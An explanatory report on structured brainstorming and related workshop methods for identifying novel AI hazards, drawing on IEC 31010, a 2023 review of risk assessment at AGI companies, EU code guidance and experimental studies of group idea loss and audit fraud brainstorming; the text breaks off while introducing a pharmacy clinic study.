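# Structured brainstorming as a way to identify new hazards from AI

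## What structured brainstorming is and how the risk standard describes it

Structured brainstorming is a group session in which a facilitator divides an issue into parts, uses prepared prompts to draw out ideas on each part, and leaves criticism for later. In safety work, the ideas are things that could go wrong. Organisations use the method by itself or as one stage of a longer risk assessment. It has appeal for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of the harms their systems might cause have not happened yet and so do not appear in accident records. It is unclear whether a group can find such hazards, even with good prompts.

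A hazard is a potential source of harm. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Hazard* reproduces the definition from ISO 45001, the international standard on occupational health and safety, which defines a hazard as a source with a potential to cause injury and ill health. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, lists a Council of Europe definition of a hazard as a dangerous event or circumstance. "Source" is the more useful word for identifying new hazards, because people can name a source of harm before it has led to any event.

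Risk is a wider term than hazard. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) is the unaltered Malaysian edition of IEC 31010:2019, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. It uses "risk" to include the effects of uncertainty on objectives. Assessors usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. For example, if the hazard is an AI model that can write working malware, one risk is that a criminal group uses it against a hospital, with some likelihood and amount of damage.

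Under clause 5 of the standard, risk assessment has three steps. In identification, people find and describe the risks. In analysis, they work out causes, consequences and likelihood. In evaluation, they compare the results with the organisation's objectives and thresholds to judge which risks matter most. If nobody names a hazard during identification, nobody will analyse or evaluate it, however serious it is.

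A hazard is novel if there are no records of past cases from which people could identify it. A catastrophe that science fiction writers have described for decades is still a novel hazard if nothing like it has happened. If another industry already has accident reports about a hazard, it is not novel, even to a company whose staff have never thought of it.

Brainstorming comes from advertising. Alex Osborn, an American executive in the field, promoted it in the 1950s with four rules, summarized in HuffPost's *Why Group Brainstorming Is a Waste of Time*: generating as many ideas as possible, favouring unusual ones, combining and refining other people's ideas, and not criticizing during the exercise. In his book *Applied Imagination*, Osborn claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Dozens of laboratory studies found the opposite, according to University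 of Groningen's *Why Brainstorming Groups Kill Breakthrough Ideas (and What to Do Instead)*. Osborn's process was deliberately informal and unstructured. Structured brainstorming adds prepared prompts but keeps the ban on criticism.

### The procedure in clause B.1.2

IEC 31010 is a joint standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard* credits the text to a working group of experts from both bodies. The current edition is the second, published in 2019. Its catalogue entry (IEC, 2019) gives a stability date of 2027, meaning the committee does not plan to change the contents before then. The Japanese Standards Association's December 2025 status list, *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025), shows no revision under way, and in August 2026 IEC's dependability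 committee still listed the 2019 edition with no successor in progress. ISO 31000, the parent guideline from which the three-step process comes, is being revised, so some of the vocabulary may change.

Clause B.1.2 begins by saying that people use the word "brainstorming" too loosely, for almost any group discussion, when an effective session takes a conscious effort to use each person's thoughts to stimulate everyone else's. The participants should have, between them, the expertise, experience and range of viewpoints that the problem needs, but the clause doesn't specify their number or roles. This condition is harder to meet for a novel hazard, because an organiser who does not know what the hazard is cannot be sure whose expertise is relevant.

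The facilitator does most of the preparation. Under clause B.1.1, which covers all the group methods, the facilitator assembles the team, obtains and circulates relevant information before the meeting, and plans an efficient structure for it. In a structured session, the facilitator also breaks the issue into sections and writes prompts for them. Once the meeting starts, the facilitator starts a train of thought and everyone is expected to contribute. A brisk pace helps ideas trigger lateral thinking. When the group exhausts a topic, the facilitator uses a prepared prompt to introduce the next. If the discussion strays too far, the facilitator can suggest a new direction or switch to a different creative thinking tool.

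Suppose a company wants to know what could go wrong if it lets an AI agent handle its customers' email. The facilitator might split the issue into what the agent can read, what it can do, who can send it messages, and what happens when it cannot finish a task. For the third part, the facilitator might ask, "Who, besides the customer, could give this agent instructions?" The group answers until it runs out of ideas, and then the facilitator moves to the fourth part, even if the group found the third more interesting.

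The output is a list of every idea from the session, with the thoughts people raised when each came up. The list has no ranking or probabilities. Analysis and critique happen separately. The standard does not explain why, but a reason follows from its description of the method. Ideas are meant to prompt other ideas, so rejecting one during the session can also lose those it would have prompted. For example, a wrong suggestion about how an agent might leak data can lead someone else to a right one. Critique during the session is also a problem for novel hazards because there are no past cases to consult. Participants would have to judge plausibility by how familiar an idea sounds, which would count against the new ideas the session is meant to produce.

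An unstructured session differs mainly in its preparation. A facilitator still starts it and everyone is still expected to produce ideas, but it is often less formal and has no prepared sequence of prompts to direct the group to the parts of the issue it has neglected. The standard allows quantitative use only for the structured form, because the structure gives the facilitator a way to take account of bias. Clause B.2.1 adds that structured techniques for identifying risk are likely to be more comprehensive than unstructured or semi-structured workshops, and make it easier for an organisation to demonstrate due diligence afterwards.

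Structured brainstorming is still open to bias. Clause B.1.1 cautions that any technique that relies on people's perceptions and opinions can be unreliable. Its examples include availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of something that has just happened, and the bandwagon effect, in which people believe things because others do. Availability bias seems especially a problem when looking for new hazards, because a group that meets the week after a widely reported AI incident could easily spend its time on variations of that incident.

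### The drafters' verdict

Table A.3 of the standard rates techniques for each step of risk assessment. Brainstorming gets the top rating, "strongly applicable", for identification. It is rated "applicable" for analysing consequences and "not applicable" for likelihood, level of risk and evaluation. The top rating is fairly common, since 16 of the table's 41 entries have it for identification, including surveys and checklists. Clause 7.2 also avoids recommending any technique as effective in any given circumstance. "Strongly applicable" therefore means that brainstorming is a suitable tool for identification, but does not indicate how many hazards a session will find.

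Clause B.1.2.5 lists several strengths of brainstorming: it encourages imagination, "which helps identify new risks and novel solutions", it is useful where data are scarce or absent and where new technology is needed, it involves key stakeholders, and it is relatively quick to set up. Table A.2 rates its need for starting information as "none". The clause gives no experimental result to support the claim that brainstorming helps identify new risks. Its two references are a book on creative problem solving for managers and an article questioning the assumptions of Osborn's technique.

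The standard lists several limitations of structured brainstorming. It is difficult to show that a session has been comprehensive. An assessor can check a list of familiar hazards against accident records to see what is missing, but there is nothing to check a list of novel hazards against, and its length is not evidence that it is complete. Some people with valuable ideas may stay quiet while others dominate, though good facilitation can overcome this, according to the standard. Free-ranging discussion also wanders off the subject and uses up meeting time.

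The remaining limitation is that groups generate fewer ideas than the same people working individually, which directly contradicts Osborn. The drafters give three reasons. Ideas in a group tend to converge, people lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak (psychologists call this production blocking), and people tend to put in less mental effort in company. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports four experiments on competing explanations of the shortfall. The drafters suggest letting people work alone for part of the time, varying the membership of teams, and combining brainstorming with methods that collect ideas individually or anonymously. Convergence is the most troubling of the three problems for finding novel hazards, because the case for brainstorming in a group is that people broaden each other's thinking.

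According to clause 5, all the techniques in the standard, including brainstorming, are most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information is available. The clause also states that for very novel issues with little past experience, conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful", and several techniques together might give a partial understanding. Clause 6.3.2 states that an assessment will sometimes miss a risk, and that organisations should set up a mechanism for capturing emerging risks and early warning signs. A single brainstorming session before a product launch would not provide such a mechanism.

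IEC's *Risk management* (2019) lists brainstorming under B.1, techniques for eliciting views from stakeholders and experts, rather than B.2, techniques for identifying risk. The standard groups techniques by their primary application, and brainstorming's is to draw out what people know, suspect or can imagine. It still has the top rating for identifying risk. Brainstorming has no built-in scheme for working through a system piece by piece, so its coverage depends on the sections and prompts that the facilitator brings, or on another technique that supplies them. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which is in B.2, is built around structured brainstorming. The fishbone method, in which a team works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes and sorts them into categories on a branching diagram, also gives brainstorming a focus. In their 2023 review of techniques for frontier AI developers,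 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett left brainstorming out of their selection because many other techniques already include it.

Evidence about brainstorming is therefore hard to separate from evidence about techniques such as SWIFT. If a SWIFT workshop finds a hazard, the guide words and the participants' thinking aloud both contributed.

### Related workshop methods

In the nominal group technique, the facilitator hands out the questions and people silently write down their ideas independently. Each person then presents their ideas without discussion. After that, the group discusses the ideas, settles on a list and votes privately. The drafters report that the technique produces more ideas than brainstorming and less pressure to conform, but that people build on each other's ideas somewhat less. Psychologists use the term "nominal group" differently, for people who work alone throughout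 and whose ideas an experimenter pools afterwards.

SWIFT is a workshop on a whole system or subsystem. The facilitator combines guide words such as "timing" or "amount" with questions from the participants that begin "what if?" or "how could?", and uses a prepared prompt list to check what the discussion has missed. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is more detailed. The team divides a design into small elements, agrees what each element should do, and applies guide words to each parameter in turn. For the flow through a pipe, "no" could mean a blockage and "reverse" could mean backflow, and the team then looks for causes and consequences. A checklist is a list of risks or categories of risk based on past experience or a theoretical model. People can use it on its own or within any of the other methods.

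| Method | What supplies the prompts | What it needs beforehand | Starting information (Table A.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured brainstorming | The facilitator's sections and prepared prompts | People with relevant expertise and varied viewpoints | None |
| Nominal group technique | Questions from the facilitator, which each person answers in writing | The participants' own ideas and experience | None |
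| SWIFT | Guide words, a prompt list and participants' "what if?" questions | A clear understanding of the system and its context | Medium |
| HAZOP | Fixed guide words for each parameter of each element | A detailed design and an agreed purpose for every element | Medium |
| Checklists | Past failures and successes, or a theoretical model | Data or a model from which to build the list | High to develop, low to use |

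A lack of history weakens checklists most directly. According to Standards Malaysia (clause B.2.2), checklists address what people already know or have imagined and are of limited use in novel situations with no relevant past. A checklist from another field may still help, but only as far as the new situation resembles the old one.

HAZOP depends instead on a finished or at least drafted design. The team divides the design into elements and applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to find deviations from what was intended. According to the standard, even a study of a good design is constrained by that design and its stated intent, and discussion can focus on details while wider or external issues go unexamined. An AI developer can write a specification for its servers and access controls, but it has no comparable specification of everything a general-purpose model will do once millions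 of people are using it. SWIFT is less tied to a detailed design because it works at the level of the system, but it can also miss hazards if the team's experience is narrow or the prompt list has gaps.

That last weakness also affects structured brainstorming, even though it needs no starting data. The facilitator needs prompts, and clause B.1.1 allows them to come from checklists and taxonomies. According to clause B.2.2, predefined categories direct thinking along particular lines, so people may overlook important aspects of risk, and general prompt words usually encourage more creativity than specific ones. A facilitator looking for novel hazards therefore has reason to keep the prompts broad, although broad prompts also make it harder to tell which parts of the problem the group has covered.

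## What the 2023 review advised frontier AI developers

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from older industries and suggested how companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could use them. They call these firms "AGI companies" because the firms say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths. Such catastrophes, they write, "have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice", although some of their causes might. Many of the hazards they cover are therefore novel.

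### How they chose ten techniques

Koessler and Schuett started from the techniques in IEC 31010. They then reviewed textbooks and international agencies' guidelines for finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, though IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

The 2023 review used four criteria to shorten its list of techniques. It left out techniques that apply only to business risks, because an AI catastrophe would affect society as a whole, and techniques that neglect unlikely but very severe events. It also left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, since no mistake in a routine task at an AI company seemed capable of causing a catastrophe. Finally, it left out many of the techniques that engineers had developed to assess hardware.

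Among the remaining techniques, the 2023 review gave priority to those that can handle complex interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, and give some clarity about the future. It preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones. Where several techniques were very similar, it kept one to represent the group.

This left three techniques for identifying risks (scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and risk typologies and taxonomies), five for analysing them and two for evaluating them. Koessler and Schuett based the selection on expert judgement and did not run sessions to compare how many hazards each technique found. They cite some measured results for the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. In a forecasting exercise that spanned 30 years,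 participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. But the facilitators had supplied the scenarios, so the result is mainly evidence about judging ideas, not coming up with them.

### Where brainstorming went

Koessler and Schuett left brainstorming out of their ten techniques and put it in an appendix table of techniques for eliciting views from experts and stakeholders. The only reason they give for excluding it is "Included in many other techniques". According to the entry, brainstorming works best with a facilitator who keeps people stimulated, makes sure someone records the ideas, and guards against digressions, groupthink and participants staying silent.

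The 2023 review's reason for excluding brainstorming includes none of its four exclusion criteria. The review excluded brainstorming as redundant, which is a milder objection than, for example, neglecting unlikely events. Its descriptions of the other techniques support this. In causal mapping, one of the ten, a group brainstorms events related to an issue, then clusters them and connects them with arrows. Several of the excluded techniques also contain brainstorming. The reasoning is circular in one case, because the review excludes hazard identification (HAZID), a type of workshop, for needing another technique "(e.g. brainstorming)" to make it concrete.

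Brainstorming has its largest role in scenario analysis, where it can be used in two steps. The organisation first develops several plausible futures, often by picking a few key events or trends, called driving forces, and combining them in every consistent way. This step can use expert forecasts or statistics, or consist of "mere brainstorming and group discussions". People then brainstorm, with more or less structure, about what risks each future creates or makes worse. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies start with brainstorming and save more elaborate versions of scenario analysis for issues that prove very complex or important. They suggest covering periods from a few months to several years, as well as emergencies such as a leaked model.

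The fishbone method is the other identification technique that relies on brainstorming. The team draws a diagram with the unwanted event at the head and the categories of causes as the bones, then keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the event is a failed tyre, one cause is mismatched tyres, and the tyres are mismatched because someone replaced an old one with a newer version. Koessler and Schuett expect this method to miss fewer risk sources than "mere brainstorming" because of its categories and repeated questions. They also warn that asking "why?" may not produce new insights on complex issues that people have long thought about.

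The 2023 review considered SWIFT similar to the fishbone method, but preferred the fishbone method because it has a diagram and doesn't restrict people to predetermined guide words. It made the same point about HAZOP, and added that HAZOP is a traditional hardware technique that may be too simple for catastrophes involving complex interactions. These reasons are not entirely convincing. The fishbone method doesn't handle complex interactions either, as the review acknowledges. Also, people asking "what if?" start from a change or failure and consider what might follow, whereas a fishbone diagram starts from an outcome that someone has already chosen. That difference seems more important for finding new hazards than the guide words.

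### An illustrative session

This invented session shows how the two techniques work together. A developer wants to know what could go wrong as its customers hand more work to AI agents. The facilitator picks two driving forces: whether agents work alone or in large teams, and whether people review all the agents' work or only a sample. Combining them gives four scenarios, and the group asks what could go wrong in each.

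| | People review all the work | People review a sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents work alone** | Reviewers fall behind and approve work they have not read | An agent makes a rare, serious mistake in work that nobody samples |
| **Agents work in large teams** | Reviewers approve each agent's part, but nobody checks how the parts fit together | One agent makes an error, nobody checks it, and other agents build on it until it has spread through the team |

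The answer in the bottom right depends on both driving forces, so a group that had thought only about single agents, or only about review, could easily have missed it. The facilitator puts this answer at the head of a fishbone diagram with four categories of causes, and the group keeps asking how each cause might come about.

| Category | A cause | How might that occur? |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | No agent notices the error | The agents are copies of one model and have the same blind spots |
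| **Task design** | Agents treat each other's output as established fact | Agents pass on results without the evidence behind them |
| **Review** | People find the error too late | Reviewers sample finished work and skip the intermediate steps |
| **Organisation** | Nobody follows up early warning signs | Managers answer for their own team's output, and nobody answers for what passes between teams |

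In the first half of the session, the group reasons forwards from a situation to what might happen in it, which can identify a hazard that nobody has named before. In the second half, the group uses a fishbone diagram to reason backwards from a named event, so it can only find new causes of that event. Some of those causes may be hazards themselves. For example, shared blind spots could do damage in many other ways.

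A fishbone diagram also can't show feedback loops. Suppose errors create a backlog, the backlog leads managers to review a smaller sample, and the smaller sample lets more errors through. The diagram would show the smaller sample as a cause of errors, but not that errors had led to it. Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping for such interactions.

The facilitator's choice of driving forces determined much of the result. Koessler and Schuett list as a limitation that scenario analysis provides no guidance on this choice, so it depends on what the participants know. If the facilitator had chosen the price of computing power and the number of competitors, the group would have discussed four other futures and might never have identified the spreading error. The session also can't establish that the hazard is new, so someone would have to check incident records afterwards.

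Typologies, which Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend", are another way to choose prompts. A typology sorts risks by abstract concepts, so it can include categories with no known cases. Google DeepMind researchers made one that classifies AI accidents by the technical source of a model's misalignment (its pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend) and by the path to catastrophe. They found that some combinations were missing from the literature. A facilitator could use each missing combination as a prompt. Koessler and Schuett similarly combine categories from a typology of global catastrophes whose only AI example was weaponisation. They arrive at a scenario in which food chains come to rely completely on AI, because people assume that machines are more reliable than humans, and then break down.

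### Was it right to leave brainstorming out?

A separate entry for brainstorming adds little if a company will brainstorm anyway whenever it does a scenario analysis or draws a fishbone diagram. A company that followed Koessler and Schuett's other advice would also do plenty of brainstorming. They advise against relying on any single technique, as IEC 31010 does for very novel issues. They also highly recommend cross-functional workshops, because many techniques need input from different parts of an organisation.

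Some of the risk assessment would happen before the company had a model to test. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% thought they should also do so before training one. Before training, staff can study previous models and make forecasts, but they can only imagine what is new about the next one.

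The exclusion means that nobody examines the quality of the brainstorming. A scenario analysis can reveal only the hazards that participants think of when they discuss each future, however carefully they built it. The appendix entry gives sensible advice on facilitation, but it omits the standard's warning that groups lose ideas and its advice to let people work alone for part of the time. The nominal group technique, which starts with silent writing, would have covered this. Koessler and Schuett excluded it because they considered it somewhat similar to Delphi, less anonymous, and most useful for making decisions about risks. But they propose Delphi mainly for estimating the likelihood of risks, which someone must identify first. Of the ten techniques, causal mapping probably comes closest to a procedure for collecting ideas from individuals, because its software allows anonymous contributions.

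The claim that the fishbone method misses less than "mere brainstorming" also has limited relevance. Koessler and Schuett cite no test of it, and they seem to be comparing the method with a session that has no categories. Structured brainstorming already has sections and prepared prompts, which serve much the same purpose as the fishbone diagram's categories.

### Guidance since 2023

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes HAZID as a structured brainstorming technique and SWIFT as guided brainstorming, but it lists identifying possible events systematically, "including events with no historical precedent", as an open problem. It argues that incident databases are a poor guide because many depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attract public attention. It also finds that many developers' safety frameworks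 concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, but cover deployment less systematically. Both driving forces in the illustration above concern deployment, so a facilitator could use prompts to address this gap.

It is also unclear what should count as a hazard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A facilitator would need some answer before the session, since participants who believe that only catastrophes count may not mention smaller harms.

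The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises the evidence for policymakers and makes no policy recommendations. It lists seven examples of methods for identifying AI risks: bug bounty programmes, expert consultation, fishbone diagrams, forecasting, risk taxonomies, scenario planning and threat modelling (a structured way to map how harm could come about). Brainstorming is not on the list, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The report mentions fishbone diagrams as a proposed way to analyse AI incidents that have already happened. It also says that evidence on whether AI risk management practices work in the real world remains limited.

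The European Union's guidance describes the process in more detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and commits signatories to "a structured process" for identifying systemic risks. Signatories first list risks that could stem from the model, starting from the types of risk in an appendix and considering incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of those risks to decide which are systemic, and add the risks that the code specifies for all signatories.

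The code's measures for identifying risks do not mention brainstorming or any other way of coming up with entries for the list, though a company could brainstorm in the expert panels or community consultations that the code suggests for gathering information. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter doubted that the AI Office could contribute much on new risks. In a statement published with it, they warned that nobody at the office was assigned to scan the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit.

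Signatories must also write scenarios, but only for risks they have already identified. Koessler and Schuett put scenarios first and identify risks by discussing them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses "scenario" much as the code does, for a chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A company could write excellent scenarios of this kind without looking for risks missing from its list. The code also requires open-ended model testing to find unexpected behaviour, which is more promising for novel hazards. But this testing needs a model, so it can't replace thinking about hazards before training.

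Developers' own documents contain little about how they identify hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mention processes such as "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting" but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta runs threat modelling exercises to anticipate misuse, and that Anthropic includes threat modelling in one of its deployment standards. A brief search turned up no account by a frontier developer of who attended such a workshop, what prompts the facilitator used or which hazards the group found. Companies may well hold these workshops without publishing the details.

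## Experiments and industrial comparisons

Most of the evidence that groups lose ideas comes from the laboratory. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block gave people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. They then formed nominal groups by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Diehl and Stroebe list 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

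### Why groups lose ideas

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out what limits people's output when they brainstorm in groups. People might be free riding, leaving the work to others because nobody will know who contributed what. They might fear evaluation and keep their odder ideas to themselves. Or production blocking might hold them back, since only one person can speak at a time.

To test free riding, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys in Tübingen how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. They told some boys that each person's output would be assessed, and others that only the pooled output would be. Personal assessment raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in real groups, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups. The boys worked harder when assessed personally, but real groups with personal assessment still had only half as many ideas as nominal groups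 without it.

In the second experiment, 36 psychology students working alone had far fewer ideas if they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that other students would watch a video of them. On the question of how to increase economic growth, the average fell from 46 ideas to 29 with judges and 24 with fellow students. If this fear of evaluation also explained the losses in groups, outside evaluators should reduce a group's output less, because its members would already fear each other's judgment. The third experiment, with 64 students, showed only a slight, statistically insignificant tendency in this direction.

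The fourth experiment tested production blocking directly. Sixty psychology students spent 15 minutes brainstorming ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together and some worked alone in the usual way. The rest worked in sets of four, each person in a separate room with a panel of lights that showed who was talking. In two of the conditions with lights, people could speak only when no one else's light was on, so they had to wait for a turn as they would in a group.

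| Condition | Did people wait for a turn? | Could they hear the others? | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by about half. Whether people could hear each other made no significant difference, so distraction by other people's talk is unlikely to be the main problem. The real groups didn't run out of time either, because talk filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so they can't develop new ones while they wait. The experiment was small, with three groups of four in each condition, but the drop in output is too large to dismiss.

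A 1991 meta-analysis of the earlier research also found that brainstorming groups did worse than nominal groups, in quality as well as quantity, but the analysts explained the losses differently. The losses were greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas onto tape instead of writing them down. The analysts thought this pattern fitted social explanations, such as fear of evaluation, much better than procedural ones, such as blocking, and that economic explanations, such as free riding, fitted worst. Experiments differ in many ways that a meta-analysis cannot separate, so the experiment with the lights is better evidence that waiting matters. But fear of evaluation may well matter more in a company than in a laboratory, because a participant's manager could be in the room.

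People can also offer fewer ideas when they believe others in their group are experts. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told some participants that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before, and others that one unidentified member had. Participants offered the fewest ideas when they thought all the others were experts, and the most when the experimenters had said nothing about expertise. Those who thought experts were present also reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe point out that these participants may instead have held back because they thought the group didn't need their ideas. Under either explanation, a sociologist invited to a company workshop with seven machine learning engineers may contribute little.

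These experiments have limits as evidence about finding hazards. Most participants in Diehl and Stroebe's own studies were students, and they discussed everyday political or social topics. The groups had Osborn's rules but no facilitator with prepared prompts, so the experiments tested something closer to unstructured brainstorming.

The scoring is a bigger limitation. In the earlier experiments, nominal groups always scored higher on total quality, but a longer list naturally has a higher total. Results for average quality and for the number of good or original ideas were inconsistent. In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe counted an idea as good if it scored near the top for both originality and feasibility. With personal assessment, nominal groups averaged 13 good ideas and real groups three. Diehl and Stroebe stopped rating quality in the later experiments because the number of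 good ideas followed the total number so closely. Relying on the total is reasonable for ideas about unemployment, but in a search for novel hazards, one idea that nobody else has had could matter more than fifty familiar ones, and a count would not show the difference.

### Auditors looking for fraud

Auditors do something closer to hazard identification, because they have to imagine how a client's managers might be deceiving them. The US auditing standard SAS 99 required a brainstorming session about fraud in every audit. *AS 2110*, a current standard from the PCAOB, which regulates US public company audits, requires the audit team to discuss the risks of material misstatement. Fraud is not a novel hazard, since there are plenty of past cases, but according to the accounting professors Beasley and Jenkins, most auditors have never come across a material fraud.

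*Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) compared auditors' individual ideas with those of their teams in a later brainstorming session. The teams had fewer ideas overall but more good ones, some of which first came up in the session. This is encouraging evidence that discussion helps, but the session was also a second attempt at the problem, and the auditors might have thought of more if they had spent longer on it alone. *Internal Auditors' Fraud Judgments* (Fretwell, Carpenter and Reimers, 2011) made the more direct comparison with nominal groups. Again, internal auditors who brainstormed together identified fewer fraud risks but more good ones.

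Chen, Trotman and Zhou (2015), in *Nominal versus Interacting Electronic Fraud Brainstorming in Hierarchical Audit Teams*, found the opposite for quality. Their participants were 111 managers and seniors from two of the four largest accounting firms, who brainstormed electronically. Nominal teams listed more fraud risk factors than interacting teams, and produced more and better hypotheses about how a fraud might work. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference in hypotheses to less experienced auditors, who put in less effort when interacting with their superiors.

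That result seems to conflict with the small effect of free riding in Tübingen, but Diehl and Stroebe's explanation of their own finding would account for both. They argued that people have little reason to free ride when a task takes almost no effort. Suggesting ways to reduce unemployment is easy, but the auditors had to work out how a finance director could hide a loss, which takes sustained thought. Working out how an AI agent could do harm in an unfamiliar setting is probably more like the auditors' task.

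The audit experiments all found that teams lose ideas, but their results differ on whether teams gain better ones. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (Hunton and Gold-Nöteberg, 2010) appeared to show, with a much larger sample of 2,614 auditors on 150 audits, that open discussion produces the fewest ideas. The paper was retracted, so it should not count as evidence for either side.

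### Remedies and the losses they address

Writing in silence first is the obvious remedy for production blocking, because nobody has to wait. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop their ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. They cite a 1974 experiment by Street in which groups of three had more ideas when each member wrote them down than when they dictated them to a recorder. The auditors in Carpenter's experiment also thought alone before they met. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams*, a review of two decades of research by Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, includes a less encouraging result. Hoffman and Zimbelman compared brainstorming with strategic reasoning, in which auditors think through how a dishonest manager would respond to the audit. Each helped, but auditors who did both, for example by answering the strategic questions alone before brainstorming,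 did not do significantly better than those who did only one.

Writing may have another advantage. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), an overview of three decades of research, reports that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones and that blocking may hide this benefit. A group that exchanges written lists could get the stimulation without waiting for turns to speak. The overview also reports that people have more original ideas when they explore a category deeply, so a facilitator could stay longer on a productive section of the problem, though this would slow the brisk pace that IEC 31010 recommends.

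Anonymous entry, usually through software, counters fear of evaluation, and typing also avoids blocking. Smith, Murthy and Engle, in *Why computer-mediated communication improves the effectiveness of fraud brainstorming*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which teams that communicated by computer did better than face-to-face teams at generating relevant fraud risks. But face-to-face meetings are easy to outperform. *Electronic Brainstorming* reports a laboratory comparison of nominal groups with groups that talked, typed anonymously or typed under their own names. The nominal groups did best overall, and they were at least as productive as the groups using software even in conditions that should have favoured the software.

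Anonymity may also make free riding easier. In Diehl and Stroebe's third experiment, when people working alone expected personal assessment, the presence of evaluators reduced the average from 102 ideas per nominal group to 66, but only from 82 to 78 when they expected collective assessment. People seem to work hardest when someone counts their ideas but nobody judges them. A facilitator can come close to this by asking everyone for a written list and removing the names before sharing the lists with the group. Beasley and Jenkins suggest something similar for shy auditors. Another remedy for free riding is taking turns. In a 1972 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe cite, Bouchard made group members contribute in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to add, and their output rose.

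Good facilitation is supposed to stop a few people from dominating and keep the group from settling on obvious ideas. There is some evidence that instructions help. Cameran and colleagues cite *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), among other work, in support of giving face-to-face teams specific guidelines. One such guideline is to hold a pre-mortem, in which people assume that the failure has already happened and explain how it came about. Most audit teams still hold unstructured sessions. Researchers at NC State (2010) found that high-quality brainstorming, using recommended practices, led to better decisions on complex issues in real audits. *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* describes a field experiment in which researchers gave audit partners guidance on leading sessions. The guidance was associated with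 teams identifying more fraud risks, including more new ones, and discussing more how managers might carry out a fraud. A risk that is new to an audit team may be familiar elsewhere, but this experiment comes closer than most studies to measuring what matters in a search for novel hazards.

Mixed teams are a remedy for convergence. *Fraud brainstorming group composition in auditing* reports that groups with a minority of highly sceptical members had more fraud ideas than groups with none, while groups with a sceptical majority did not. The less sceptical members tended to regard the sceptic as the group's best member because of the sceptic's unusual insights. This supports inviting one or two people who distrust the system under discussion, but it is not direct evidence for mixing professions, the kind of variety organisers more often have in mind.

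None of these remedies protects an unusual idea after the session. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. If hazard workshops work the same way, a team could think of a novel hazard and then drop it from the shortlist because it sounds implausible. Keeping the full list, as IEC 31010 requires, at least lets someone reconsider the hazard later.

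### Two workshops on the same clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested structured brainstorming on a working service, the community clinics that pharmacists run in north London for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They held one workshop using SWIFT, which is based on "what if?" questions, and another using healthcare failure modes and effects analysis (HFMEA), in which a team works out how each step of a process could fail and rates the likelihood and severity of each failure. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The workshops had different participants but the same facilitators, and both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

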